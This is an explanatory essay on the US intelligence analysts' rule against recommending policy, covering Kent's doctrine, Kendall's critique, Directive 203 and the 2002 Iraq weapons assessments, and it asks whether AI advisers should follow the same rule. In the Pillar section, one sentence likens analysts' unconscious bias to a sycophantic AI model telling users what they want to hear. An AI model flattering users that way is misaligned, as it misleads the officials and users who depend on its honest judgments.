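# The intelligence analysts' rule against recommending policy, and whether AI advisers should follow it

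## What the rule against recommending policy says, and where it came from

A rule allows intelligence analysts in the United States to tell an official what is happening abroad and what will probably happen next, but not what to do about it. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who spent seventeen years at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), gave the rule its best-known form in a 1949 book. It has since become part of training courses, a directive and official guidance, and people inside the agencies have argued over it for most of that time.

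The advice goes to policymakers, meaning the president, cabinet secretaries, and the assistant secretaries and White House staff who handle a subject day to day. Some analysts work inside a policy department, such as those in the State Department's intelligence bureau, but the CIA belongs to no department. The Director of National Intelligence, a post Congress created in 2004, oversees all the intelligence agencies. The Senate confirmed the present director, Jay Clayton, by 51 to 47 along party lines, according to ABC News' *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence* (2026). The Director's National Intelligence Council coordinates National Intelligence Estimates, the most authoritative written assessments the agencies produce. The council depends on staff lent by the agencies, and Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine*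 (November 2026) described the CIA as reluctant to lend them.

An AI system could work under the same rule. An evidence-only AI adviser would give officials facts, judgments about what is true or likely, and forecasts of what would probably follow from a given option, but it would not say which option to choose. Whether that design is sensible depends a good deal on what the rule forbids human analysts to do, which is less than the slogan suggests, and on what its makers expected it to achieve.

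### Kent's doctrine and his reasons

Kent came to the question through his service in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the US intelligence service during the Second World War. His unit once worked around the clock for several days in the Library of Congress to support the Allied landings in North Africa. In 1945 the branch moved to the State Department with 1,500 people. State split the researchers among its regional bureaus, under the assistant secretaries who ran policy there, and in mid-1946 Kent resigned. He then wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. Jack Davis, a CIA analyst who had served under Kent and later taught the agency's analysts, gives this account in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*.

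Kent called the officials "doers". In his account, the job of intelligence is to keep the doers well informed, "to stand behind them with the book open at the right page", and to remind them of any awkward fact they have overlooked. It does not set objectives, draft policy, make plans or carry out operations. If the doers ask, it is also "to analyze alternative courses without indicating choice". Those last words are the nearest thing the rule has to a founding text. They allow an analyst who has been asked to compare courses of action and work out where each would lead, but not to pick one.

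The doctrine also held that analysts should have their own chain of command, separate from the officials who use their work. Kent's main reason was that analysts working for those officials might slant their judgments toward the boss's "policy", by which he meant a line or view rather than a presidential decision. He thought analysts had enough trouble reaching sound judgments on hard questions without also wondering which answer the boss wanted. Kent knew that working directly for policy officials could also turn analysts into operators, bury them in trivial questions and lower research standards. Good administration could fix those problems, at least in part, but he saw separation as the only remedy for slant.

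Kent also thought that sound policy needs both analysts' knowledge of the outside world and officials' knowledge of American politics. This implies, though Davis does not say so, that an analyst who recommends a policy has only half the knowledge the recommendation requires.

Kent admitted that keeping analysts apart from policy had drawbacks. Officials do not naturally trust intelligence, he wrote, and they doubt that its producers will answer for their mistakes. Analysts who lack officials' confidence and do not know what is on their minds cannot serve them. He therefore conceded that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close. He still opposed handing the analysts over to the policy side, which he thought might prove "too heroic a cure for both disease and patient". He settled for keeping the two organizations separate while continuing to try every known way to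 make each familiar with the other.

In practice, Kent gradually put more weight on keeping analysts separate from policymakers. He ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which drafted the National Intelligence Estimates, from 1952 to 1967. By the later years he was warning a colleague that analysts who "go downtown" would become policy advocates and start to serve power instead of truth. By then he was also concerned about credibility. He thought intelligence people wish to know everything, to be believed, and to influence policy for the good, and he wanted the wishes kept in that order. Analysts who put influence first, he argued, come to seem "just another policy voice, and an unwanted one at that", and lose their influence too.

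Kent returned to the problem of distance in lectures he gave to CIA and Defense Department analysts in the early 1970s. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003) examines his surviving notes. Kent told his students that a warning is complete only when the analyst has warned and the official "hears, believes, and acts". If the official never reads the paper, doubts it, or believes it but files it away, then by Kent's definition there has been no warning.

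This makes the analyst's success depend on an action that the analyst may not urge. Kent's modest definition of acting eases the conflict with the rule. The official has to take the warning seriously, at least enough to call colleagues together to discuss it, but remains free to choose the policy. Even that asks a lot of the official. Kent reckoned that contingency planning for even a minor crisis in a small country would involve perhaps a hundred officers, and the official already had a full-time job. Analysts, meanwhile, dread missing something and so warn too often, and officials know this and discount what they hear. Only a conclusion that went beyond the evidence would reliably get their attention, and Kent ruled that out: "It ain't honest. It ain't prudent." He suggested only that analysts take care not to overload officials, that officials try not to become too hardened to warnings,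 and that the two talk more.

The same lectures include a case of the opposite fault. In September 1962 a national estimate judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba, though the missiles were on their way. Kent afterwards asked the government's four leading Soviet experts how they had reacted to the estimate, and all four said they had believed it. Analysts and most officials shared the same view of Soviet caution. The only doubter Kent names is the CIA's director, John McCone, who was away when the analysts produced the estimate and had only intuition to set against it. Kent thought McCone's intuition would have converted nobody. He called an estimate that coincides with its readers' own opinion a Siamese twin, and thought it the worst case. Separating analysts from policymakers organizationally had not stopped the two groups from making the same mistake.

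### Kendall's reply

Willmoore Kendall, a political philosopher who had worked for about a year as an intelligence analyst, reviewed Kent's book in the journal *World Politics* in July 1949. He thought Kent had misunderstood the whole function of intelligence. Kent's analysts studied the world so that bureaucratic planners could understand it, whereas Kendall wanted analysts to help "politically responsible" leaders, especially elected ones, change it.

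Kendall's sharpest charge was a "compulsive preoccupation with prediction". He wrote that American intelligence, still influenced by Pearl Harbor, treated the course of events as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" and thought its job was to read it aloud. The intelligence agencies had recently felt shamed because they could not tell the Secretary of State the day and hour of an uprising in Bogotá. Kendall called predictions of that kind absolute, and another example is "General de Gaulle will come to power in six months". He preferred a contingent prediction, which would list the factors that will decide whether de Gaulle comes to power and explain how outside action could influence each of them.

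The contingent version recommends nothing and does not even assume that Washington wants de Gaulle in power. It identifies ways to influence the outcome, which an official who opposed de Gaulle could use against him. Kendall and Kent were therefore closer than their tone suggests on whether an analyst may choose the policy. They disagreed about what analysts should study. Kendall complained that reports under the existing practice never considered any American policy except the one in force, because alternatives counted as "domestic matters", and that research had to stop at the three-mile limit even when the question led into the United States. Kent would have allowed analysts to compare policies if officials asked, but officials might never ask. As Davis reads him, Kendall did not believe officials would give analysts guidance until analysts offered them more.

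Davis doubts there was any debate. Kent thanked Kendall in his preface, among some thirty others, and then seems to have ignored the review. Few people supported Kendall in 1949. Some thought his mixing of intelligence and policy irresponsible, and his apparent wish to have analysts serve the leaders of Congress was well outside the mainstream. His position also has a difficulty, since the wise men he describes, close to power and occupied with solutions, sound a lot like the policy planners he scorned.

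### Gates, opportunity analysis and the charge of politicization

Kent's version suited the 1950s. President Eisenhower held regular National Security Council meetings, and the briefing books included the estimates. Ray Cline, who later headed the CIA's analysis, compared this to football, with a play for the analysts in every huddle, and the process under Kennedy to basketball, with players who never stopped moving. Nixon and Kissinger thought poorly of CIA analysis. The agency had moved to suburban Virginia in the early 1960s, and its analysts had grown more specialized and, in Davis's word, "self-satisfied". Most were content to write good papers and assume that people would read them because they were good.

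Robert Gates set out to change this when he ran the CIA's analytic directorate from 1982 to 1986. His time on the National Security Council staff had convinced him that the agency's analysts understood foreign governments but not the one they served. He wanted every assessment to spell out what its key judgments implied for American policy, and preferably to point to an opportunity or threat that its readers faced. Analysts, he said, had to be "down in the trenches with the policymakers". His approach combined Kent's earlier call for guidance with much of Kendall's view.

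Many analysts resisted, some on principle and others because they preferred familiar ways of working. Davis was then teaching a course on intelligence successes and failures, and his students, experienced analysts and first-line supervisors, regularly cited Sherman Kent against Gates. Even so, analysts wrote many more memorandums for particular officials, briefed more in person, and joined operations officers in new centers for counterterrorism and counternarcotics. But Kendall's own method was still not widely used by the start of the 1990s.

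The resistance reached the Senate in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush nominated Gates to head the CIA. Former colleagues, among them the Soviet specialist Melvin Goodman, testified that he had slanted analysis of the Soviet Union to suit the views of William Casey, the agency's director under Reagan. Gates denied it, and the Senate confirmed him. The complaint was about slant in Kent's sense, which can occur in a paper that recommends no policy. Gates addressed the subject again as Director in a 1992 article. CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014), an anthology for new officials, summarizes the article as a discussion of how analysts can stay objective and of the difference between real and perceived politicization.

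The movement toward policy continued after the hearings. Several outside panels reviewed intelligence in 1996, and most thought analysts were still too far from policy. Davis's *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* collects their verdicts. A commission under the former defense secretary Harold Brown accepted that closeness could corrupt analysis, but called the problem manageable and concluded that becoming irrelevant to government was the greater danger. A working group of the National Strategy Information Center, a Washington policy institute, went further and held that analysts' purpose is to help officials shape the future, not to predict it.

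They wanted what is called opportunity analysis, which an earlier publication from the same institute divides into four parts. Analysts would identify openings to advance American interests by diplomatic, military, economic or covert means; the vulnerabilities of foreign leaders and movements; the factors that the United States can influence; and the likely results of given American courses of action. Douglas MacEachin, who ran CIA analysis from 1993 to 1995, compared the analyst to a football scout. The scout studies the other team's strengths and weaknesses so that the coach can draw up a plan, but does not forecast the final score. During the game, he sits high up with binoculars and reports what the coach can exploit.

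A scout does not call the plays, so comparing analysts to scouts leaves the ban on recommending policy in place. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because a scout knows which team he is on, but an analyst who identifies an opportunity has to assume whose purpose it serves. In *Ways To Make Analysis Relevant But Not Prescriptive* (2002), Fulton Armstrong, a CIA officer then on the National Intelligence Council, drew on having seen officials use "national interest" for four different things: the safety of the country, the preferences of an administration, the wishes of a strong constituency and the convenience of a bureau. Analytic papers customarily ended with a section on implications for the United States, and Armstrong warned that this section could become prescriptive just by describing a hopeful outlook that happened to match a policy. He still favored writing about opportunities,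 because he thought warning alone was worse. He called it "somewhat extortionary" because it takes one reading of the national interest for granted and leaves the official exposed with nothing to act on. In his view, good opportunity analysis would show how a development affects several interests at once.

Analysts at CIA workshops in 1993 and 1994 objected more bluntly that close support for officials encourages politicization. In *Facts, Findings, Forecasts, and Fortune-telling*, Davis answered by defining politicization as the distortion of analysis, by failing the standards of objectivity, to support a world view or policy preference. By that definition, helping an official with a politically charged problem is not politicization. If the president wants to pursue a goal in some country despite poor odds, analysts owe him both a plain statement of the odds and any insight that might improve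 them. Davis argued that rigor about evidence and inference, rather than distance from officials, protects analysis.

The underlying disagreement with Kent is more about psychology than policy. Kent thought no amount of professional virtue would protect an analyst's work from a boss with a view. Davis himself noted that analysts can let their own preferences skew a paper without realizing it, and a safeguard that depends on the analyst's rigor is weakest when that happens.

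The record of the separated system, however, counts against Kent. In *Truth to Power?*, Gary Schmitt, a lead writer of the 1996 working group's report, lists what the system missed: North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, the split between Moscow and Beijing, the Cuban missiles, the Tet offensive in Vietnam, the Soviet move into Afghanistan, and Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Schmitt adds that independence gives an agency interests of its own. For much of the Cold War, the CIA's prestige rested on correcting the Pentagon's estimates of Soviet forces. When Secretary of State Alexander Haig asserted early in the Reagan years that Moscow was behind international terrorism, CIA analysts, by Gates's account, at first set out to prove him wrong and left well-documented indirect Soviet support out of their early drafts.

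The Haig episode is stronger evidence than the list of surprises because it shows analysts slanting their work without being pressured, a problem Kent's design had no remedy for. Any system for predicting wars and coups will miss many, and nobody records its correct predictions as carefully. Schmitt also does not show that analysts working more closely with officials would have done better. By Kent's account, most of the president's advisers agreed with the 1962 estimate.

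### The law and Directive 203

The present rules date from the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. The act requires someone under the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that finished intelligence is timely, objective, "independent of political considerations", based on all available sources and consistent with proper tradecraft, or analytic method. It also provides for alternative analysis and for an official to whom analysts can take complaints. The five requirements for finished intelligence do not mention recommendations, and a report that ended with one could, on paper, meet them all.

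The Director's office (ODNI) turned the requirements into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in June 2007. The first version, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists notice *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*, required analysts and managers to provide assessments not distorted "with the intent of supporting or advocating a particular policy". Under the current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), assessments must not be "distorted by, nor shaped for, advocacy" of an audience, agenda or policy viewpoint, and a preference for a policy must not influence analytic judgments. This version is stricter because it drops the reference to intent, so it also covers an analyst who slants an assessment unintentionally.

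That ban belongs to the second of the directive's five standards, independence from political consideration. The others require analysis to be objective, to be timely, to draw on all available intelligence sources, and to meet nine tradecraft standards. Under those nine, analysts must:

- describe the quality and credibility of their sources
- express and explain uncertainty
- keep the underlying intelligence apart from their own assumptions and judgments
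- analyze alternatives
- show relevance to the customer and address implications
- argue clearly and logically
- explain how a judgment has changed since earlier analysis, or that it has not
- make accurate judgments
- use visual material where it helps

The titles of some of these standards don't fully explain what they require. Under the standard on accuracy, analysts should not avoid a difficult judgment to lower the risk of being wrong. The standard on alternatives concerns rival hypotheses about what is happening or may happen, not rival policies. The standard on uncertainty requires an analyst who states a likelihood to take the term from one of two parallel sets, and the directive strongly discourages mixing them.

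| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

A confidence level describes how good the basis for a judgment is, which is separate from how likely the judgment says something is. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could take "high confidence" to mean "very likely", when an analyst may have high confidence that something has an even chance of happening. Kent would have approved of the table but expected it to help little. He told his students that when an estimate calls something probable, at odds of three to one, officials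 soon treat it as certain and everyone forgets the one-in-four chance that it is wrong.

An ombuds has limited power to enforce the standards. The ombuds is a senior executive in the Director's office who holds no other post there, takes complaints in confidence and can open inquiries into politicization, bias or poor tradecraft. Analysts from other agencies normally have to exhaust their own agency's procedures first. In January 2021, for example, the ombuds reported to the Senate intelligence committee on attempts to politicize analysis of Russian and Chinese interference in American elections. John Ratcliffe, then the Director and now head of the CIA, let the report go out unchanged.

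So the directive bars advocacy, but it also pushes analysts toward policy. The standard on customer relevance asks them to add value by addressing prospects, context, threats or "factors affecting opportunities for action", and that last phrase sums up Kendall's program. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* finds even this too weak, since relevance to the decision-maker comes fifth of nine standards, on the sixth page of an eight-page document, and a reader might conclude that it hardly matters. The two demands are compatible, because an analyst can identify an opportunity for action without recommending it. But analysts have to judge where the boundary lies, and the CIA's own anthology calls the line of policy advocacy "often hazy and subjective".

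The flat prohibition is in the guidance around the directive. *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the intelligence community's public website, states in its opening paragraph that the IC "does not make policy recommendations", as part of the definition of what the agencies are for.

The directive does not appear to have changed in 2025 or 2026. Technical amendments followed the 2015 version, including one that strengthened the ombuds and another that made yearly training in the standards compulsory. *IC Analytic Standards* gives June 2023 as the latest approval date. ODNI still includes the directive on its official list. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives* records several 2025 amendments and withdrawals of other directives but none for this one. That is weak evidence, because the FAS list also omits this directive's amendments after 2015. ODNI could also have revised the directive without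 publishing the change.

### Five levels of advice

The rule is easier to apply to a case than to state in general. Suppose Tarvia, an invented country, is selling missile parts to a state under an arms embargo, but also lets American aircraft use one of its airfields. The president is considering sanctions on Tarvia. An adviser could say any of the following, each going a step further than the last.

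1. Fact: Tarvian ships delivered missile guidance parts to the embargoed state fourteen times between January and June.
2. Assessment: Tarvia's president probably approved the sales, and his main motive is probably hard currency.
3. Conditional forecast: if Washington cuts Tarvia's state bank off from dollar payments, the sales will likely fall by more than half within six months, and there is a roughly even chance that Tarvia will close the airfield.
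4. Comparison of options: cutting off the bank would probably reduce the sales most and would put the airfield at risk. Sanctions on the two trading companies behind the shipments would probably reduce the sales less, and are unlikely to cost the airfield. A private protest would very likely achieve nothing and cost nothing.
5. Recommendation: the president should sanction the two companies now and hold the bank in reserve.

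The rule lets analysts compare options but not recommend one. A recommendation requires deciding how much missile proliferation the airfield is worth, and no amount of reporting from Tarvia can settle that. Armstrong leaves that decision to the official on democratic grounds, because the official won an election or works for someone who did. Kent wanted to separate analysis from policy so that the analysis would be right. Armstrong's reason concerns who should make the choice, so it would still hold if analysts never slanted anything.

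Armstrong also gives real examples of this division. Analysts judge whether Argentina's economic policies will let its government survive, and officials decide whether Argentina deserves help. Analysts report whether Cuba is supporting terrorist activities, and officials decide whether it stays on the list of state sponsors. He compares analysts to radiologists, who take the picture and read the spots on it but leave the diagnosis and the cure to the doctors. The comparison leaves analysts too small a role, because a judgment that Tarvia's president approved the sales is a diagnosis, and officials want it. Colin Powell, as Secretary of State, asked his analysts for what they knew, what they did not know and, most of all, what they judged. He told them that the decision after that was his alone. Bowman Miller, who spent 25 years in the State Department's intelligence bureau, remembers this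 as liberating in *Intelligence and Policy* (2018). He found that analysts who were not responsible for the decision could drop the defensive "allegedly" and "reportedly".

The comparison of options is the least settled of the five. Kent allowed it on request. The directive doesn't mention it by name and has only general language on implications and opportunities. Miller's bureau works inside the State Department, and its analysts sit in on policy meetings, where they may offer opinions on policy questions if asked but avoid recommending alternatives or criticizing choices outright. Miller reads Kent as saying that intelligence has no business suggesting policy choices "until or unless asked". That is looser than what Kent wrote, which allowed analysts to compare options when asked but never to choose among them. The difference matters when an official at a meeting asks the analyst what they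 would do.

There can also be little practical difference between a comparison and a recommendation. If everyone in the room knows that the president will not risk the airfield, an analyst who presents the comparison above has in effect picked the trading companies, without breaking the rule. An analyst who left out a fourth option that would have looked better than any of these would not have broken it either.

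Advice can stay below the line and still be bad. Davis also ranked analysis by how well the reader can see its support, from verified facts, to findings that organize them, to forecasts that come with an argument, to "fortune-telling", his name for judgments that come without one. A veteran official called the last kind "the tablets handed down by the intelligence priesthood". When an official demands a bare prediction, Davis advised analysts to give an "If, Then" projection instead, stating what drives the situation and which assumptions the prediction depends on. In the Tarvian case, the forecast about the state bank follows the rule against recommending, but it is close to worthless without a sentence explaining why the bank cannot easily route its payments through another currency.

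### The British arrangement

British analysts are also expected not to recommend policy, but they work much closer to officials. Percy Cradock, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body that issues Britain's agreed national assessments, wanted analysts and officials in "separate but adjoining rooms", with connecting doors and walls thin enough for each side to hear roughly what was going on next door. If the two were too separate, he thought, assessment would become inward-looking and produce little of interest to decision-makers. Miller groups him with Kent as an advocate of thin walls, which fits Kent's views in 1949 better than his later worry about analysts going downtown.

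In practice, the British and American systems differ in who writes the analysis. One of the 1996 panels, a task force of the Twentieth Century Fund, held up the British system as a model because policy officials take part in it "at every step, from writing to approving intelligence analysis", as Davis reports. The panel trusted high analytic standards to keep politicization out. In an American agency of Kent's design, officials give guidance and read the result but don't take part in drafting. Cradock's own position joined intelligence and policy more closely than his metaphor of two rooms suggests, because he was Margaret Thatcher's adviser on foreign policy while he chaired the committee.

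## Iraq, 2002: a wrong assessment produced under the rule

In September and October 2002, American and British analysts assessed Iraq's weapons while their governments were considering an invasion. Neither group recommended a policy, and both were wrong about the weapons. The public versions of their assessments were worded more confidently than the secret ones. British analysts worked much closer to officials than the Americans did, so comparing the two cases also shows whether analysts' distance from officials made a difference.

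### An estimate in three weeks

The agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the administration had not asked for one. As Arms Control Today noted in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, Vice President Dick Cheney had already said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones. The request came from Congress, where four Democratic senators wrote between September 9 and 17 to President George W. Bush or to George Tenet, who as Director of Central Intelligence ran the CIA and oversaw the other agencies. Senator Dianne Feinstein told Bush that Congress needed an estimate before it voted on any resolution. Senator Bob Graham also asked how an American attack would affect Iraq's neighbors and how Saddam Hussein would respond.

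The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives the fullest account of the drafting. Four national intelligence officers, the senior specialists on the National Intelligence Council, divided the work and began by copying text from earlier papers. They circulated a draft on September 23, went through it with the agencies' analysts in one all-day meeting on September 25, and sent out a second draft the next day. The heads of the agencies approved the estimate on October 1. An analyst at the Department of Energy said the process normally took four to six months and left "a little bit of blood on the floor". No outside experts reviewed the draft. The council's vice chairman thought they would have been "an amen chorus", because none of them held a different view.

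In the declassified summary, *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the analysts judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably including 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents. They thought that its biological program was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War, and that Iraq was developing a drone, probably to deliver biological agents. Most agencies believed that Iraq was also rebuilding its nuclear program and was likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009.

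Three agencies dissented on particular points. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence made "a compelling case" that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear weapons program. Much of the argument concerned high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were meant to be rotors for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but the State Department's analysts thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. The Department of Energy agreed that the nuclear program was restarting, but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. Air Force intelligence thought the drone was so small that it must be mainly for reconnaissance.

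The phrase "most agencies" made the split over the tubes look more lopsided than it was. Of the four agencies that analyze intelligence from all sources, two (the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency) thought the tubes were for centrifuges and two did not. The dissenters included the government's nuclear experts. The majority came from also counting the agencies that intercept communications and take satellite pictures, which do not analyze intelligence from all sources.

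The key judgments contain no advice about invading Iraq, but they include conditional forecasts that bear on the decision. The analysts thought Saddam was for now avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States because exposure would give Washington a stronger case for war. They thought he would probably attempt clandestine attacks on American soil if he feared an attack that threatened his regime, and that in desperation he might help al-Qaeda carry one out. They had low confidence in these forecasts, but anyone who believed them had reason to think that an invasion could provoke the kind of attack it was meant to prevent.

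After the invasion, American inspectors searched for the weapons and found no stockpiles. President Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to find out what had gone wrong. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) concluded that the main assessments "were all wrong". The only significant judgment that held up was that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed.

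### How the caveats disappeared

On October 4, three days after the agencies approved the estimate, Tenet released a public paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The CIA's deputy director had ordered it separately in May, after a meeting at the White House, and later testified that the request came from a committee of senior officials under the National Security Council. The drafters were unhappy with their summary, so in September they used the estimate's key judgments instead, edited for release. The Senate committee compared the two texts, and these were the main differences.

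| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological program | "We judge" that all key aspects are active | All key aspects are active |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tons, though "we have little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tons |
| Aluminum tubes | Names the Energy Department as dissenting | "Some" specialists think the tubes are for conventional weapons |
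| Drone | Gives the Air Force's dissent and its reasons | "Most analysts" think it is probably for biological agents |
| Biological attack on the United States | Probable if Saddam fears for his regime, or possibly for revenge | Possible, with no condition attached |

The national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, a post Paul Pillar held from 2000 to 2005, was in charge of the public paper. He told the committee that he had asked the drafters to avoid "we" because nobody had decided whose name the paper would carry. He considered this a point of style, and thought readers would understand from the heading "key judgments" that these were judgments. The committee pointed to a 1998 white paper on Iraq that used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt with words such as "probably" and "apparently". Other officials said that naming the dissenting agencies might have helped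 Iraq develop a cover story for the tubes. They left out the forecasts about when Saddam would use his weapons partly because they had low confidence in them, and partly because publishing them would have revealed to Saddam what the Americans thought he was thinking.

Although each explanation is plausible on its own, the changes together made Iraq look more dangerous. They also made an invasion look less dangerous, because the missing forecasts were about retaliation. The committee concluded that removing the caveats "misrepresented their judgments to the public". The CIA released the forecasts only when committee members asked for them. The White House published more of the classified text in July 2003, and the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints that text and underlines the words missing from the public version.

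Pillar said in a 2006 PBS *Frontline* interview that the paper was meant to strengthen the public case for war and that he regretted his part in it. The paper could do that without recommending war.

### The British dossier

Tony Blair's government had published its own dossier on September 24. The Joint Intelligence Committee, under its chairman John Scarlett, took responsibility for the text. In a foreword, Blair wrote that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The dossier also said that Iraq could use some of these weapons within 45 minutes of an order, but did not explain that this claim probably concerned battlefield munitions rather than missiles that could reach other countries.

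Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led the first full review of the intelligence, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004). He and his colleagues found "no evidence of deliberate distortion or of culpable negligence", and no sign that the policy concerns of senior officials on the committee had biased its secret assessments. They were more critical of the dossier, which left out the committee's warnings about how little intelligence it had. Its judgments went to the outer limits of that intelligence, although not beyond them. The government had wanted a document to argue for its policy, and Butler's team thought that writing it had strained the committee's neutrality. They recommended that future chairmen be people "demonstrably beyond influence", and so probably in their last job.

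Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, in *The Report of the Iraq Inquiry* (2016), cleared the prime minister's office of improperly influencing the dossier's text. But it found that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified". The dossier's foreword stated Blair's own belief, which went further than the committee's judgments, and Chilcot thought the committee should have told him plainly that the intelligence did not establish this beyond doubt. Chilcot also found that neither the analysts nor the policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons.

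British analysts worked more closely with policy officials than American analysts did, but they made much the same error, and both countries' assessments lost caveats on the way to the public. This is weaker evidence than two independent trials would be, because the two countries shared intelligence and some of the same bad sources. Still, it is hard to blame the mistake on how close analysts were to officials.

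### What the American inquiries found about pressure

The Senate committee found no evidence that administration officials "attempted to coerce, influence or pressure analysts" to change their judgments on Iraq's weapons. Cheney had visited the CIA five to eight times between September 2001 and February 2003, but the committee concluded that the visits were not attempts at pressure and that the analysts who briefed him did not see them that way. It blamed the wrong assessment on poor analytic method and "group think", and found that analysts had presented their judgments as known facts.

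The committee reached its finding on pressure mostly by asking analysts. Its chairman, the Republican Pat Roberts, repeatedly appealed for them to come forward, and his staff asked those they interviewed whether they had been pressured. None said that pressure had altered a judgment on Iraq. A CIA biological weapons analyst said, "it might be that our assessments suited what they needed", but denied that anyone had pushed. At one closed hearing a State Department analyst did report pressure, but it concerned Cuba. An under secretary had berated him for changing the draft of a speech about Cuban biological weapons and had later tried to have him moved to other work. The analyst kept his job and did not change his assessment. He had, however, come close to editing policy by cutting a sentence that called for international observers at Cuban laboratories, partly because he distrusted inspections.

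There were more signs of political pressure on the analysis of Iraq's links with al-Qaeda. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization spoke to about 24 people after a complaint about a June 2002 paper on the subject. About six mentioned pressure from the administration and several others implied it, mostly meaning that they were asked the same questions repeatedly. When he asked whether anyone had pushed them into a conclusion they were uncomfortable with, all of them said no. The committee found that analysts had been under "tremendous pressure" after September 11 to avoid missing a threat, and had written more boldly as a result.

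Every member voted for the report, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report* (2004). But three Democrats, Jay Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, attached a statement saying it was "no coincidence" that the errors in the estimate all ran in one direction. Officials had announced their conclusions before analysts wrote the estimate, and the senators thought this alone created pressure to conform. When Rockefeller made the point in public, Roberts, standing nearby, denied there was evidence that any analyst had been unduly pressured, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*.

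Silberman and Robb's commission also found that analysts "did not make or change any analytic judgments in response to political pressure", but that the prevailing belief in Saddam's weapons affected their analysis. Some analysts sensed that a challenge to that belief would be unwelcome, and managers at the CIA's weapons center rewarded papers that supported it. An Energy Department official denied any political pressure, but added that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. The commission could not pursue the matter with policymakers, because Bush's order did not authorize it to examine how they had used intelligence.

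In 2008 the Senate committee, then chaired by Rockefeller, took up that question in a report on whether intelligence supported officials' public statements. It found that their statements about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons generally matched the estimates. Their statements about the nuclear program matched the majority view but left out the disagreements. The intelligence did not support their suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda had a partnership, and it contradicted the claim that Saddam was prepared to give terrorists weapons of mass destruction to attack the United States. The report did not revisit the finding that nobody had pressured the analysts.

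### Climate or plain error

Pillar, by then retired, challenged the inquiries in a 2006 *Foreign Affairs* article, *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*. He argued that asking analysts whether anyone had openly pressured them would catch only the crudest kind of politicization. Analysts knew by 2002 that war was coming and which conclusions their readers would welcome. They might lean toward those conclusions without noticing, much as a sycophantic AI model tells users what they seem to want to hear. Pillar also thought that officials had shaped intelligence by choosing the questions. If officials repeatedly ask for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, analysts spend their time looking for links, and the number of papers on the subject makes it look as if there is something to find.

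The June 2002 paper on al-Qaeda supports Pillar on this second point. The CIA's head of analysis had told its writers to "lean far forward" and see how far they could stretch the evidence. They did, and in the paper they called their approach "purposefully aggressive". The CIA's Near East specialists, who were more cautious, did not endorse the paper. Nobody falsified anything, but writers asked how far they could stretch the evidence were very unlikely to play down Iraq's links to al-Qaeda.

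His point about climate is harder to test, because analysts influenced in this way would sincerely deny it. It is also hard to reconcile with what the officer for the Near East told Silberman and Robb's commission. He described a "zeitgeist" of official interest in Iraq's weapons, but said it had not dictated the analysts' view, and that he did not see how they could have reached a different one on the evidence they had.

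Robert Jervis, a Columbia University political scientist who studied intelligence failures for the CIA, attributed the mistake mainly to ordinary analytic error. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he noted that foreign intelligence services, including those of countries that opposed the war, also believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Analysts had yielded least on the claim officials pushed hardest, that Saddam was linked to al-Qaeda. In Jervis's account, they were wrong about the weapons because the conclusion was so plausible. Saddam had built and hidden such weapons before, and he was obstructing inspectors even though this did his country great harm. Analysts therefore read ambiguous reports as confirmation and did not ask what evidence they should expect to see if the weapons existed. Jervis thought better analysis would have made them less certain but would not have led them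 to the correct conclusion.

According to the commission, the tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts set this aside because the tubes could also work in centrifuges, and they treated Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. They thus counted evidence against the centrifuge theory as support for it, just as they did evidence in its favor. Nearly all the reporting about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

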